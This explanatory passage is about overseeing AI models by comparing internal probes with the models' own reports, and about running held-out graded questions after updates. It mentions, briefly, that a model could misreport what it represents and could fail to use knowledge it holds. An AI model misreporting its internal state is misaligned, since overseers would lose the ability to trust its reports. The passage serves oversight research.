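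When the probe and the report disagree, at least one score is misleading, but the overseer can't tell which from the disagreement alone. The probe may be scoring a kind of question it wasn't trained on, as when the trivia probe gave low scores to correct mathematics answers. The report may reflect reasoning that took place after the probe's reading, or the model's commitment to an answer it has misjudged. Further training may have shifted the activations. The model could also be misreporting what it represents, but a disagreement alone is poor evidence of that because the other explanations are so common.

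*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which tested whether models recognize analogies, recommends comparing probes with prompted answers for this reason. On rhetorical analogies, probes on open models found information that the same models failed to use when asked. On analogies between stories, the two methods agreed, but both scored only about 0.35 out of 1. A closed model reached 0.82 by answering in words, so agreement between the two methods can mean that both have missed the same thing.

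An overseer can learn more by keeping a set of questions whose answers can be graded out of all training and running both methods on it after every update to the model. If the old probe gets worse but a newly fitted one does well, the information is still there in a different form. If the new probe does badly while the report does well, the report may depend on reasoning or on a signal that this kind of probe can't read. If the new probe and the report both get worse, the model may have become harder to assess, and neither score should be used to decide which answers go unchecked. This test can't cover tasks that nobody knows how to grade.
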